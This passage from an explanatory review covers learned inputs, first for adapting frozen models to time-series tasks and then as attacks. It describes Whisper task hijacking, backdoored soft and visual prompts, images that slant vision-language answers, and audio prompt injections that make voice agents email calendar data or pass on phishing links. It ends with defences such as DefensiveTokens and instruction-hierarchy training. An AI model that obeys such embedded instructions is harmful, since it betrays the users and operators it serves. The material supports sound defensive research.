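The table also contains the best evidence that the language model helps. Time-LLM's published errors are lower than those of every simpler version on six of the eight datasets. Tan and colleagues write that they reproduced the original results, but on the illness data their re-run gave an error of 2.017, while the original paper reported 1.435. If the published figures are right, the language model did help, at least by this measure. By the other measure, the average absolute error, the published figures beat all the simpler versions on only three datasets and tied on two. Even then, most of the differences are a few per cent, which is a small improvement for 7 billion extra weights.

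### Is it the pretraining?

Tan and colleagues also gave CALF's language model random weights to test whether its training on text was useful, which removing the model can't show. When they trained these weights on the time series, the model had the lowest error 8 times, against 3 for the pretrained version. When they kept the language model frozen, pretraining helped a little. The pretrained model had a lower squared error than the random one on seven of eight datasets, but never by more than about 3%.

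Tan and colleagues next shuffled the input to see whether the language models rely on the order of events. On one dataset, shuffling raised Time-LLM's error by 52% and that of its simpler versions by 50 to 56%. On the illness data, the increase was 99% for Time-LLM and 73 to 77% for the simpler versions, which suggests that Time-LLM made somewhat more use of order there. CALF and OneFitsAll showed no consistent difference from their simpler versions. They conclude that language models have no special ability to represent sequence in these tasks.

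Pretraining should help most when training data is scarce. With a tenth of the training data, Time-LLM had the lowest or joint lowest error in 8 of 14 comparisons, and on two datasets its squared error was about 9% below that of the best simpler version. But those Time-LLM figures come from its original paper, and re-runs with the full data gave worse results than the published ones. With CALF, the version without a language model did better in 12 of the 14 comparisons.

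*Random Initialization Can't Catch Up* addresses this point by comparing pretrained language models with randomly initialised ones in forecasting with little data. The pretrained models keep improving long after the random ones have stalled, though model size and the way the numbers are fed in also make a large difference. The pretrained models' advantage is good evidence that something learned from text carries over when data is scarce, and it weakens any general claim that pretraining is irrelevant. But a random copy of the same large network is easier to beat than a small model designed for forecasting, and someone with a series to forecast would want to know whether the pretrained model beats the small one.

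Tan and colleagues similarly limit their own conclusion. They tested only forecasts of evenly spaced series, not classification or questions about a series. In the notes to their code, they say that language models have great potential for forecasts that draw on context. For example, a model that can read about a planned strike may predict traffic better than any method that uses only past traffic. Time-LLM's benchmarks contain almost no text of that kind.

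### Specialised models in 2025 and 2026

When Yang and colleagues reached for a speech recogniser in 2021, they had few general models of time series to choose from. Several now exist. Feofanov, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Turning TS2Vec into a Foundation Model for Time Series Classification*, compared frozen models by training only a simple linear classifier on their features. They used 128 datasets from the UCR archive and 27 from UEA, a collection in which each example has several parallel series. These are some of the average accuracies:

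| Source of the features | Original purpose | Weights | UCR | UEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch22+ | Hand-chosen statistics | none | 77.0% | 67.6% |
| MOMENT | Time-series forecasting | 161 million | 79.8% | 71.7% |
| TiRex | Time-series forecasting | 16.5 million | 82.0% | 72.5% |
| Chronos-2 | Time-series forecasting | 44 million | 82.4% | 72.4% |
| TiViT-H | Images | 277 million | 82.9% | 73.3% |
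| TiConvNext | Images | 180 million | 83.5% | 73.5% |
| TS2Vec-FM | Time-series classification | 1.6 million | 83.3% | 75.3% |
| MantisV2 | Time-series classification | 2.2 million | 83.6% | 75.5% |

On UCR, one of the image models comes within 0.2 points of the best specialised model and beats the hand-chosen statistics by more than six points. The image models use no learned input, so this is cross-domain reuse by linear probe rather than reprogramming. The comparison doesn't include image models with random weights, so it doesn't show how much of the accuracy depends on training on photographs.

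The specialised models get the same or better results with about a hundredth of the weights. TS2Vec-FM, the model that Feofanov and colleagues built, was pretrained entirely on artificial series, so a shortage of real recordings was no obstacle. These results cover only classification and don't settle the argument about forecasting, but they remove much of the practical case for using a speech recogniser to classify heartbeats. Chen lists the lack of a good pretrained model in the new field as one of the main reasons to borrow a model from another, and that reason largely no longer applies to time-series classification.

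## Learned inputs used against a model's owner or users

Elsayed and colleagues imagined in 2018 that an image or sound file might take over someone's digital assistant, but they tested only image classifiers. Researchers have since used learned inputs to hijack a speech recogniser, models that answer questions about pictures, and commercial voice agents. Some adapted prompt tuning or visual prompting, changing little except the goal.

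### One speech recogniser, adapted and attacked

OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper can transcribe speech in its original language or translate it into English. An encoder processes the sound and a decoder writes the text. The decoder starts from a few special tokens, one of which sets the task.

Whisper transcribes poorly when two people talk at once. Ma, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Whisper with prompt tuning to target-speaker ASR*, adapted it to transcribe only one chosen speaker. They gave the frozen model a numerical profile of that person's voice, along with soft prompts in the encoder and decoder. With the largest Whisper, the word error rate (like the character error rate, but for whole words) fell from 78.9% to 17.6%. Adding new vectors in every layer lowered it to 14.8%.

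The starting figure is a weak baseline because the unmodified model had no input indicating which speaker to transcribe. Other ways of training the medium-sized Whisper make a fairer comparison. Prompts with 1.3 million trained values reached an error rate of 13.9% and LoRA reached 12.0%, while fine-tuning all 763 million weights did worse, at 18.8%, probably because the training set was small. Like *Extending Whisper*, *Adapting an ASR Foundation Model for Spoken Language Assessment* (2023) trains soft prompts for Whisper with the weights fixed, but it places them only in the decoder.

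Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, learned a short sound that makes Whisper translate when its operator has set it to transcribe. They assumed that an attacker can't access the tag that sets the task and can only add sound before the speech. The learned sound raises the probability of the English text that Whisper would have produced in translation mode. As in prompt tuning, the same learned input is used for every example and the weights stay frozen.

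| | Adaptation | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Transcribe one of two speakers | Translate although set to transcribe |
| Learned input | Vectors in the encoder and decoder | A sound before the recording |
| Access needed to learn it | Gradients | Gradients |
| Access needed to use it | Embeddings | Audio input only |
| Result | Word error rate down from 78.9% to 17.6% | English output in 95 to 98% of cases, for four languages |

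The attack's figure comes from a language detector, so it measures whether the output was English, not how good the translation was. For French, the attack's translations were about as good as those from Whisper's ordinary translation mode, with BLEU scores of 17.5 and 17.4. For German, the attack scored 13.0 and the ordinary mode 18.9. With Russian speech, 167 of the outputs began with the same stock phrase, which appeared only once without the attack.

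Raina and Gales also tried two weaker sounds, which switched only 62% and 43% of the French recordings to English. Almost every recording came out either fully in English or fully in French. That fits the idea that the sound selects one of the tasks Whisper learned in training, much as a prefix could in the small sorting models that Petrov and colleagues studied. In this pair, the adaptation went further than the attack, because Whisper could already translate but could not follow one speaker among two.

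Raina and Gales build on earlier attacks against speech recognisers and cite neither prompt tuning nor adversarial reprogramming, so the resemblance between the methods doesn't mean that one came from the other. Attacks that tamper with prompts provide better evidence of direct reuse.

### Prompts with a hidden trigger

A learned prompt picks up whatever patterns its training examples contain. The transcripts that Ma and colleagues first used had no punctuation or capital letters, so Whisper stopped producing either when given the learned prompt. Someone who trains prompts for other people can deliberately add a harmful behavior, which the recipient is unlikely to notice because the prompt is a file of numbers.

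A prompt with a backdoor works normally until an input contains a trigger, such as certain words or a small patch in a picture, and then the model gives an answer the attacker has chosen. Backdoors could plausibly spread through prompts because people trade prompts in online marketplaces and may pay a service to train them.

Researchers have planted backdoors in most kinds of prompt. *PoisonPrompt* (Yao, Lou and Qin, 2023) backdoored AutoPrompt's hard prompts and two types of soft prompt, on BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA. *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) backdoored the learned border of Bahng and colleagues, and *Not All Prompts Are Secure* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) backdoored the learned tokens of visual prompt tuning.

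| Study | Tampered prompt | How often the trigger worked | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Hard and soft prompts for text | Over 90% | Under 10 points |
| Huang and colleagues | Border around an image | 99.5% or more | 3.2 points at most, usually under 1 |
| *Not All Prompts Are Secure* | Tokens in a vision transformer | 97.9% on average | Mostly under 2 points |

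(The figures for the border are for backdoors with a single chosen answer. With three triggers for three different answers, success dropped to 78% in the worst case.)

A drop of several points in accuracy might alert someone who had a clean prompt for comparison, but a buyer usually doesn't have one. In *PoisonPrompt*, backdoors worked better in soft prompts than in hard ones. The soft prompts' triggers worked at least 97% of the time, and they lost less accuracy.

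Forcing a single answer is also much easier than doing a task well. With one tampered hard prompt, BERT judged the relation between two sentences correctly only 41% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three answers, but the prompt's trigger still worked 90% of the time. Similarly, an added input can easily push a linear model towards one label for every example, even though it cannot reprogram the model to do a new task.

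Huang and colleagues found that the border's backdoor worked less often when the trigger was farther from the border. On a ResNet-50, it worked 84% of the time at a distance of 26 pixels but only 18% of the time at 54 pixels. The early layers of such a network combine only neighbouring pixels, which probably explains why a distant trigger and the border hardly affect each other. Training the trigger together with the border restored most of the lost success on three of the four models, but on the ResNet-50 the success rate reached only about 62%.

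In *Not All Prompts Are Secure*, the attacker is a cloud company that trains the prompt and runs the model. It keeps one extra learned token that switches on a backdoor. Without the token, the model gives correct answers even for pictures that contain the trigger, so a customer's tests don't detect the backdoor. But a company that runs the model could return false answers without any learned token, so the switch matters mainly because it helps a dishonest provider pass inspections.

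Users who train their own prompts are still exposed if the underlying model comes from an attacker. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) alters an image model to include a backdoor that activates only when the model receives both a prompt the user has later learned and a trigger. The attacker has to guess what the victim will do, so they alternate between learning a prompt for similar data and adjusting the model's weights to suit it. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, the trigger worked 98.7% of the time. The attack also succeeded when the victim used a different form of prompt from the one the attacker had simulated. Checking the prompt file would not reveal the backdoor, because it is in the model.

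All these attacks also need someone to put the trigger into an input. They determine the model's answer to that input but don't give the model another task, so they are closer to universal perturbations than to the adversarial reprogramming of 2018.

### Images that slant a model's answers

A soft prompt is of little use to an outsider who wants to influence somebody else's assistant, because the outsider can't insert vectors into the model's input. But if the assistant uses a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and answers in text, a suitably altered picture can act as a soft prompt. The image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and the language model receives them alongside the embeddings of the user's question.

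Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, used this to make pictures that carry hidden instructions. Suppose someone posts a share-price chart online, and a reader asks a model whether to buy. The altered chart looks almost unchanged to the reader, but it leads the model to describe the share favourably. The model still answers the question and describes the chart, so the reader has little reason to be suspicious. In tests, ChatGPT judged about 96% of the answers relevant to both the question and the picture.

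Zhang and colleagues compared the pictures with written instructions to do the same thing. Each cell gives the success rate of the written instruction first and that of the altered picture second:

| Instruction | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be positive | 61% / 44% | 68% / 41% | 36% / 43% |
| Be negative | 16% / 33% | 25% / 5% | 2% / 18% |
| Answer in Spanish | 79% / 80% | 1% / 21% | 1% / 37% |
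| Take a Republican slant | 22% / 45% | 27% / 18% | 13% / 27% |
| Add an advertisement | 36% / 51% | 9% / 33% | 1% / 49% |
| Add the attacker's link | 11% / 22% | 9% / 25% | 1% / 31% |

The altered pictures beat written instructions in 14 of the 18 cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training these models to describe images suppressed abilities of the underlying language models, and that the altered pictures restore them. For example, LLaVA's language model can evidently write Spanish, although LLaVA almost never did so when asked. But the written instructions were easy to beat, because all three models are older open models that follow instructions poorly.

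Some pictures failed. One that was meant to make InstructBLIP's answers negative made them less negative than the 26% rate for unaltered pictures. Making the changes less visible reduced the success rate of the "positive" picture on MiniGPT-4 from 44% to about 25%, and JPEG compression reduced it to 23%, compared with 18% without any attack. A version with a patch survived compression, but a person can see the patch.

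### Sounds that take over a voice assistant

The most recent of these measurements are of audio-language models, which take a recording and respond to a user's typed or spoken request about it. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered recordings so that the added sound resembles natural reverberation. The attacker controls only the recording, which might be a meeting or a piece of music, and doesn't know what the user will ask.

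The attacks targeted 13 open models with 2 to 9 billion weights. Average success ranged from 79% to 96% across six kinds of misbehaviour, on requests that the attacker had not used in training. SpeechGPT was the most resistant, with attack success rates of 15% to 42%. It converts sound into only 1,000 possible tokens, whereas two comparable models have more than 16,000. The smaller set leaves an attacker fewer ways to alter the input.

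Three of the models could use tools, and altered recordings made them search the web, download a file, or read a user's calendar and email its contents to the attacker. This is close to the captured assistant that Elsayed and colleagues imagined. The two-step email attack succeeded only 59% of the time on Voxtral Mini, because that model often asked the user to confirm before sending anything.

Chen and colleagues then sent recordings to three commercial voice agents, one from Microsoft and two from Mistral:

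| Induced behaviour | Phi-4 Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts as if it can't hear | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Gives false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Takes on another identity | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These rates overstate the chance that a freshly made recording succeeds, because Chen and colleagues sent only recordings that had already worked on their own computers. The first two agents are also commercial versions of open models that the researchers had used to make the recordings. The rates fell considerably on Voxtral Small, which is a harder test because it shares its audio encoder with Voxtral Mini but has a different and larger language model. The researchers did not attack the voice modes of ChatGPT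 or Gemini, so the experiment provides little evidence about the largest commercial assistants.

Long recordings also weakened the attack. When the recording grew from one minute to ten but the altered part stayed the same length, the success rate on the smallest model dropped from 97% to 58%. The altered sound shares the model's attention with the rest of the input, the same problem that Wang, Chen and colleagues identified in prefix tuning. Lengthening the altered part raised the success rate back to 89%.

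### Why some learned inputs transfer and others don't

An attacker who lacks the victim's model can learn an input on a similar one and hope that it transfers. This has mostly failed for pictures used against vision-language models. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports tests on more than 40 open models, using pictures optimised to make a model break its safety rules. The pictures worked on the models they were optimised for, but hardly at all on others, even when the models shared an image encoder or a language model. Transfer partly succeeded only between near-identical models, such as two versions from different points in the same training run.

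Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic about their slanted pictures, reporting that those made for one version of MiniGPT-4 shifted the tone of four other open models. But changing a model's tone is easier than jailbreaking it, and they reported the best of ten versions of each picture. GPT-4o gave positive answers 23% of the time with the "positive" picture, compared with 28% with an unaltered one. The "negative" picture raised negative answers only from 5% to 6%. GPT-4o had also barely responded to learned pixels when researchers tried to adapt it for legitimate tasks.

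Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks on the data that models share can transfer between them, while attacks on a model's internal representation usually can't, because two networks may give the same answers and still store information differently.

Suppose a network represents each input by two numbers and outputs the first. An attacker who adds (1, 0) to the representation raises the output by 1. A second network computes the same function but stores the two numbers in the opposite order, so it outputs the second. Adding (1, 0) to its representation doesn't change its output. But a change to the original input affects both networks' outputs equally, because they compute the same function.

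Real representations have thousands of numbers, which makes an accidental match very unlikely. Gupta and colleagues prove that if the second network's representation is a random rotation of the first's, the effect of the best attack shrinks on average to about

√(2 / (πH))

of its original size, where H is the number of values in the representation. For H = 4,096, that is about 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to help the victim as to harm it.

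Their experiments fit this account. They trained soft prompts to jailbreak one language model and then used them on others with embeddings of the same length. The prompts worked on the original model but had almost no effect on most of the others. When they instead optimised ordinary text against two vision-language models and tried it on 14 more, the success rate ranged from 0% to 100%. It tended to be higher on models built on the same language model.

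The theory is less clear about pictures. Gupta and colleagues count a picture as shared data when it goes into an image classifier, but as a change to the representation when it goes into a vision-language model, because the model's language part receives the picture only as vectors from an encoder. This distinction is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since someone has to decide which inputs count as data. Their more specific prediction, that pictures transfer between vision-language models whose representations are sufficiently alike, is easier to check. They found that this does happen, and the results for Voxtral Small, which has the same audio encoder as Voxtral Mini, suggest the same for sound.

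Altered pictures can still cause errors in models the attacker has never seen. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) reports that its attack transfers strongly between models that match pictures with captions, and extends it to models that write captions or locate objects. These attacks make a model retrieve or describe the wrong thing. That is a looser goal than making it follow a particular instruction, because many wrong answers count as success.

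### What each party needs

Learning an input usually takes much more access than using it:

| Case | Needed to learn the input | Needed to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning for one's own task | Gradients | Access to the embeddings |
| Reprogramming from queries | Many queries that return scores | Ordinary queries |
| Sound that switches Whisper's task | Gradients | A chance to add sound before the speech |
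| Tampered prompt | Gradients and data for the user's task | A user who adopts the prompt, and a chance to place the trigger |
| Poisoned base model | Control of the weights, and data like the user's | A user who adopts the model, and a chance to place the trigger |
| Altered picture or recording | Gradients of the victim's model or a close relative | One chance to place a file that the victim's model will process |

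Open weights let a developer train a soft prompt, but they also let an attacker optimise an input directly in embedding space, without having to find real words. Attackers have used token search like AutoPrompt's against chat models with safety training. Closed models may be vulnerable too, since a provider's fine-tuning service can leak information that helps an attacker improve an input.

In other respects, the attacker's task is harder than the developer's. A developer can test a prompt on the actual model and knows what the input will look like. Someone who plants a recording doesn't know what the user will ask, has to keep the change to the recording inconspicuous, and may not know which model will process it. Chen and colleagues leave for future work attacks that learn only from a model's responses. The reprogramming of commercial services in 2020 showed that such learning is possible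 in principle, but it can take a very large number of queries.

The easiest commercial targets at present are therefore products whose models are closely related to open models, as in the Microsoft and Mistral cases. A low success rate gives their users only limited protection, because a file on a public website may reach thousands of assistants. Even the 14% success rate for phishing links on Voxtral Small could be worth an attacker's effort.

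## Whether adaptation and hijacking can be told apart

Hijacking means making a model pursue a task that the person or organisation entitled to set its task has not authorised. An operator might hope to prevent it by checking every input, letting legitimate adaptation through and blocking the rest. The following argument implies that no such check can be perfect:

1. Developers and attackers learn the same kind of input by minimising the same kind of loss.
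2. Authorisation is what separates adaptation from hijacking, and the model's computation does not record who has authorised what.
3. A filter that receives only the input therefore has to infer authorisation from content.
4. A useful general model has to accept new tasks through its input, so the operator can't simply block every input that sets a task.

Therefore, no filter on inputs alone can stop all hijacking and keep all adaptation.

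The problem is clearest when a legitimate input and a hostile one are identical. Suppose an email assistant receives the sentence "Delete every message from last week" 1,000 times. In 990 cases the user typed it, and in the other 10 an attacker planted it in an incoming email. A filter that receives only the sentence has to treat all 1,000 cases alike. Blocking the sentence rejects 990 legitimate requests, and allowing it lets 10 attacks through. More training data would not help, because the sentence contains no information about who wrote it.

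### Developers and attackers minimise the same loss

To adapt a frozen model with gradients, someone chooses the output y that they want for each example x, then looks for an added input P that lowers the average of

−log p(y | x, P)

The same formula describes the 2018 attack and prompt tuning, whoever chooses y. In the attack, P is a frame of pixels and y is the ImageNet label that stands for a digit. In prompt tuning, P is a stack of vectors and y is the text of the answer.

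Salman and colleagues designed "unadversarial" patterns that make objects easier to recognise. These patterns are just as close to ordinary adversarial examples, because designers of both compute the same gradient but step in opposite directions.

Learned inputs often look abnormal, so a filter could detect them, but it could also block legitimate ones. The 2018 frame looks like coloured noise, and AutoPrompt's best words for film reviews don't form a sentence. Legitimate learned inputs can look at least as strange. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, trained five vectors that protect a language model from hostile instructions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the absolute values in an ordinary token's embedding add up to 34 on average, compared with 4,332 for the protective vectors. A filter that removed abnormal embeddings would remove this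 defence.

Attacks can also look normal. Elsayed and colleagues hid an adversarial program in an ordinary photograph, and a hostile instruction can be written in plain English. An abnormal input is therefore evidence that someone used an optimiser, but not of who used it or why. Filtering out abnormal inputs still makes sense where legitimate users have no reason to submit learned inputs, such as in an app that identifies garden plants.

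### When developers have more access

Developers can often reach parts of a model that attackers can't. A provider might let only its own engineers insert vectors among the embeddings and accept only text from everyone else. The provider could then treat any soft prompt as authorised without examining the vectors themselves.

This protects the embeddings but not the inputs, which customers and attackers both use. A customer who adapts a commercial image service by learning pixels, as Tsai and colleagues did in 2020, uses the same interface as someone who wants to abuse it. Bahng and colleagues see it as an advantage of visual prompts that people can use them to adapt online services they can reach only through inputs. An altered picture can also act like a soft prompt. When a model's weights are public, customers and attackers can both compute its gradients too.

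Restricting access is a good defence where it is possible, but it doesn't refute the argument about filters, because the provider relies on knowing who sent the input, and that information comes from outside the input.

### Marking where text comes from

An operator could give the model that kind of information by marking each piece of text with its source. A similar approach can work well in databases. In an attack called SQL injection, someone types a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and leave blanks for the data. The database then treats whatever fills a blank as data, even if it looks like a command.

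David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in December 2025 against expecting the same of language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he argues that a language model does not inherently distinguish instructions from data, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes, may therefore never have a complete fix.

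Chat systems use special tokens to mark whether a passage comes from the system's operator, the user or an outside tool such as a web search, but it is difficult to get models to rely on these tokens. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained classifiers on models' internal activations and found that a text's style affects how a model represents the text's source more than the tokens do.

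Fine-tuning can hide this problem. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to separate system text from user text often learned shortcuts, relying on the type of task or on how close a passage was to the beginning of the text. More varied training examples partly helped, but mostly fixed one shortcut at a time. Changing the position numbers that the model receives with its tokens gave it a clearer signal of the boundary between system and user text.

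*ASIDE* (2025) builds the mark into the embeddings. The method leaves the embeddings of instructions unchanged and rotates those of data by a fixed amount. With a 90-degree rotation, for example, a token whose embedding is (2, 1) in an instruction has the embedding (−1, 2) in data, so the vector that enters the first layer depends on the token's role. The rotation adds no trainable values, whereas learning a second set of embeddings would double the size of the embedding table and require a lot of training text with labelled roles.

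Such designs weaken David C's point about language models, since the network no longer receives instructions and data in the same form. But they don't guarantee that later layers will use the difference correctly, whereas a database enforces it by construction.

Even a perfect mark would record only where a text came from, not whether its instructions are authorised. If a user asks an assistant to carry out the installation steps on a web page, those steps are authorised even though they come from outside. Someone with a stolen password, on the other hand, can send hostile requests that carry the user's mark. Marks are good evidence of authorisation, but the operator still has to decide what each source may ask for.

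### Models that need no new tasks

Many models are used for only one task, so their owners could refuse every new task without losing anything. Chen, Wang and colleagues describe a method called Jatmo that uses this idea. It fine-tunes a basic language model on a single task without including any instructions, so the resulting model cannot follow instructions, including hostile ones.

This blocks the simplest attack, writing down what the model should do, but not necessarily a learned input. The image classifiers of 2018 had never received an instruction, yet adversarial programs made them count squares. Elsayed and colleagues compare this to "weird machines", exploits in which carefully chosen inputs make a computer system run computations its designers never intended. Adversarial training barely reduced the programs' success at making classifiers recognize digits.

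A narrow model is still much safer than a general one. An attacker has to learn a program instead of writing a sentence, which requires gradients or many queries, and a hijacked classifier can only return labels. Only general models have to accept new tasks, so the argument that filters are futile doesn't apply to narrow models, whose owners can use a very strict filter if they want no adaptation.

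### Why defence is still possible

The argument rules out a perfect filter that uses only inputs, but it does not rule out defences that avoid inferring permission from the sentence itself. In the email example, recording whether each sentence arrived inside an incoming message separates all 10 attacks from the 990 genuine requests. Asking the user to confirm each deletion would also stop the attacks, but the user would have to click 990 more times to approve the genuine requests.

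An imperfect filter can also be useful when hostile and legitimate inputs mostly differ in content. David C warns against the common practice of blocking a list of phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because attackers can rephrase a request in endless ways. A filter that recognises broader patterns can do better, but making it stricter usually also blocks more legitimate use.

Ye, Cai and colleagues describe this trade-off in their survey of reprogramming and prompting. Overly rigid safeguards may stifle useful adaptation, while weak ones allow widespread misuse. Adversarial training, for example, can make a network much harder to reprogram, which hinders a hospital with little data as much as an attacker.

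### Hard cases

Whether a researcher who makes an image-moderation service classify medical scans is adapting or hijacking it depends on the provider's terms. If the terms allow any lawful use, the researcher is adapting the service. If they forbid medical diagnosis, using the same pixels is hijacking, even though the researcher pays for the computation and has good intentions. The provider's permission wouldn't make the diagnoses reliable.

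Bahng and colleagues imagine a pedestrian wearing a pattern that helps cars detect them. The pedestrian doesn't ask anyone for permission, but the pattern helps the car with a task it already has, so this is neither hijacking nor a new task. The effect could be large. In image tests by Salman and colleagues, a patch 5% the size of the picture raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 points across 15 kinds of image damage.

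If someone stuck the same pattern on a lamp post, however, cars might brake for a person who isn't there. That would be an attack, although it wouldn't change the car's task either. The two uses differ in whether a pedestrian is present, so authorisation doesn't settle every question about misuse.

A user who downloads a prompt file authorises only some of what it does. Someone who installs a soft prompt for sorting reviews has agreed to the sorting, but not to a hidden trigger that forces a false answer. The same vectors produce both behaviours, so the user can't accept one and reject the other. A digital signature could prove who made the file, but not what it does.

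Responsibility is also unclear when a shared prompt causes harm. Ye, Cai and colleagues describe a situation in which a user redirects one company's model with a prompt from an online community, and this harms a fourth party. They ask whether the developer, the prompt's designer or whoever deployed the system should be liable, and call for legal rules on this.

Hijacking can also be hard to separate from legitimate influence when the instruction is inside a document. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score a CV, and the applicant has added hidden text telling the model to approve the CV for interview. This is hijacking, because the recruiter sets the task and the applicant doesn't. But the model can't ignore the document, because the rest of the CV has to influence the score. An applicant who writes "I would be an excellent choice for this role" is also trying to influence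 the score, and legitimately. The model has to use the CV as evidence without treating it as a command, and persuasive writing can fall between the two.

Finally, an operator may add a safety prompt that makes a model refuse some user requests. To the user, this resembles hijacking, since somebody else's input overrides the request. It is adaptation if the operator is entitled to set limits, as a tutoring service is when it tells the model to give hints instead of answers. But an operator could use the same power to slant the model's advice towards products it sells. A rule that puts operators above users doesn't determine which of these uses is fair, and users can't inspect a safety prompt made of learned vectors.

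### Learned inputs as a defence

DefensiveTokens, the five vectors of Chen, Wang and colleagues, are a form of prompt tuning. A normal soft prompt sets one task for every input, whereas DefensiveTokens have to let the user set any task while making the model ignore instructions in the accompanying data.

The researchers trained the vectors on about 51,000 examples, as in ordinary prompt tuning. They left half of the examples unchanged and inserted a hostile instruction into the data of the rest. The target was always the undefended model's answer to the original example. Training the vectors, which contain about 20,000 values, took an hour on four graphics processors.

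The table shows the average results for four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Lower numbers are better for the three kinds of attack. Answer quality is how often a judge model preferred the tested model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Defence | Hand-written attacks | Optimised attacks | Attacks on tool use | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 95.2% | 26.6% | 29.8% |
| Reminder of the user's task after the data | 11.0% | 99.8% | 12.8% | 29.9% |
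| DefensiveTokens | 0.24% | 48.8% | 5.2% | 29.7% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0.20% | 28.8% | 0.6% | 28.1% |

Against hand-written attacks, the protective vectors do nearly as well as fine-tuning and hardly affect answer quality. They are much weaker against optimised attacks, which use gradients to find tokens that make the model obey. These attackers knew the vectors and took them into account, and their success rate ranged from 25% on Llama 3.1 to 74% on Qwen2.5.

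Moving the vectors from the start of the input to the end reduced answer quality on Llama 3.1 from 28.5% to 5.1%. DefensiveTokens also require the system to put the user's instruction and the outside data in separate, marked sections, and they offer no protection when the user is the attacker. Developers can leave them out when a task involves no untrusted data, an option they don't have with a fine-tuned model.

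Reprogramming can also protect a model from a backdoor. In *REFINE*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) consider someone who has acquired an image classifier that may contain one. The new owner can't retrain the model but has unlabelled pictures similar to its training data.

Their method first shuffles the meanings of the model's labels, so that the output "cat" might now mean "ship". It then trains a network to transform each picture so that the frozen model still gives the right answer under the new meanings. The training targets are the model's own predictions on clean pictures. A picture of a ship has to change enough for the model to call it a cat, and a trigger rarely survives such a large change.

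The researchers tested the defence against seven types of backdoor on CIFAR-10 and on 50 ImageNet classes. The triggers worked 81 to 100% of the time without the defence and at most 2.7% of the time with it. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than three percentage points on CIFAR-10. They report that it improved on ImageNet, but their figures show small gains in three cases and losses in four, the largest being 4.5 points.

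The defence depends on shuffling the labels. Without the shuffle, six of the seven backdoors on CIFAR-10 still worked at least 63% of the time. The shuffle also acts somewhat like a secret key, since an attacker doesn't know which one the owner will choose. When the researchers fine-tuned a backdoored model to withstand the defence, using a random shuffle of their own, its trigger worked only about 1% of the time. This result is encouraging, but a stronger attack might be possible.

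The method transforms every picture, so it does not have to tell good inputs from bad ones. However, it uses a trained image network to adapt the transformation to each picture, which is much more elaborate than the single fixed pattern used in 2018.

Chen, Lorenz and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness*, found that using one visual prompt for all images doesn't protect a classifier from adversarial examples. The attacker can fit a perturbation to each image, while the prompt stays the same. They therefore trained a separate prompt for each class and adjusted these prompts together. The method improved robustness and ran 42 times as fast as classical test-time defences.

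Another option is to start with a model that is already robust. *Towards Robust and Accurate Visual Prompting* (2023) found that a visual prompt on an adversarially trained model inherits the model's robustness but also its lower accuracy on ordinary images.

### Training models to rank instructions

A provider can train the model to give some sources priority over others instead of adding a protective input. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5 Mini this way at OpenAI in *IH-Challenge*. From highest to lowest priority, the sources are the system message, written by the model's provider; the developer message, written by whoever built the application; the user message; and tool messages, which come from outside sources such as web pages.

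They define the ranking with sets. Let B₀ be all possible responses and Cᵢ the responses that satisfy the instructions of source i. Starting with the source of highest priority,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

Suppose the system message requires a reply in JSON, a structured data format, and the user asks for the word "kiwi". The model should follow both instructions because they are compatible. If a web page then includes an instruction to reply in plain prose, no response can satisfy all three, and the model should ignore the one on the page.

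This rule settles conflicts between instructions but doesn't establish whether an instruction is authorised. If the web page contains an instruction to include a link to a shop, the model can follow it without breaking any other instruction. Taken literally, the rule then requires the model to obey the page, unless a higher-priority message forbids following instructions from tools.

During training, a second language model attacked the first. It received the high-priority instruction, wrote a conflicting message, and used feedback on whether the attack had worked to revise the message within a limited number of attempts. A short program graded each response, which left less room for error than grading by a language model. Some tasks penalised needless refusals, for example when a message says that a password isn't confidential, so that the model couldn't score well by refusing every request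 that mentions a password.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness to people who adapt their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Developer's instruction against user's | 83% | 95% |
| System's instruction against developer's | 86% | 86% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |

Training also reduced unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7% when the system message contained a safety policy. Scores on science and mathematics questions stayed about the same. Chat quality fell modestly, which is an example of the drawback that Ye, Cai and colleagues describe.

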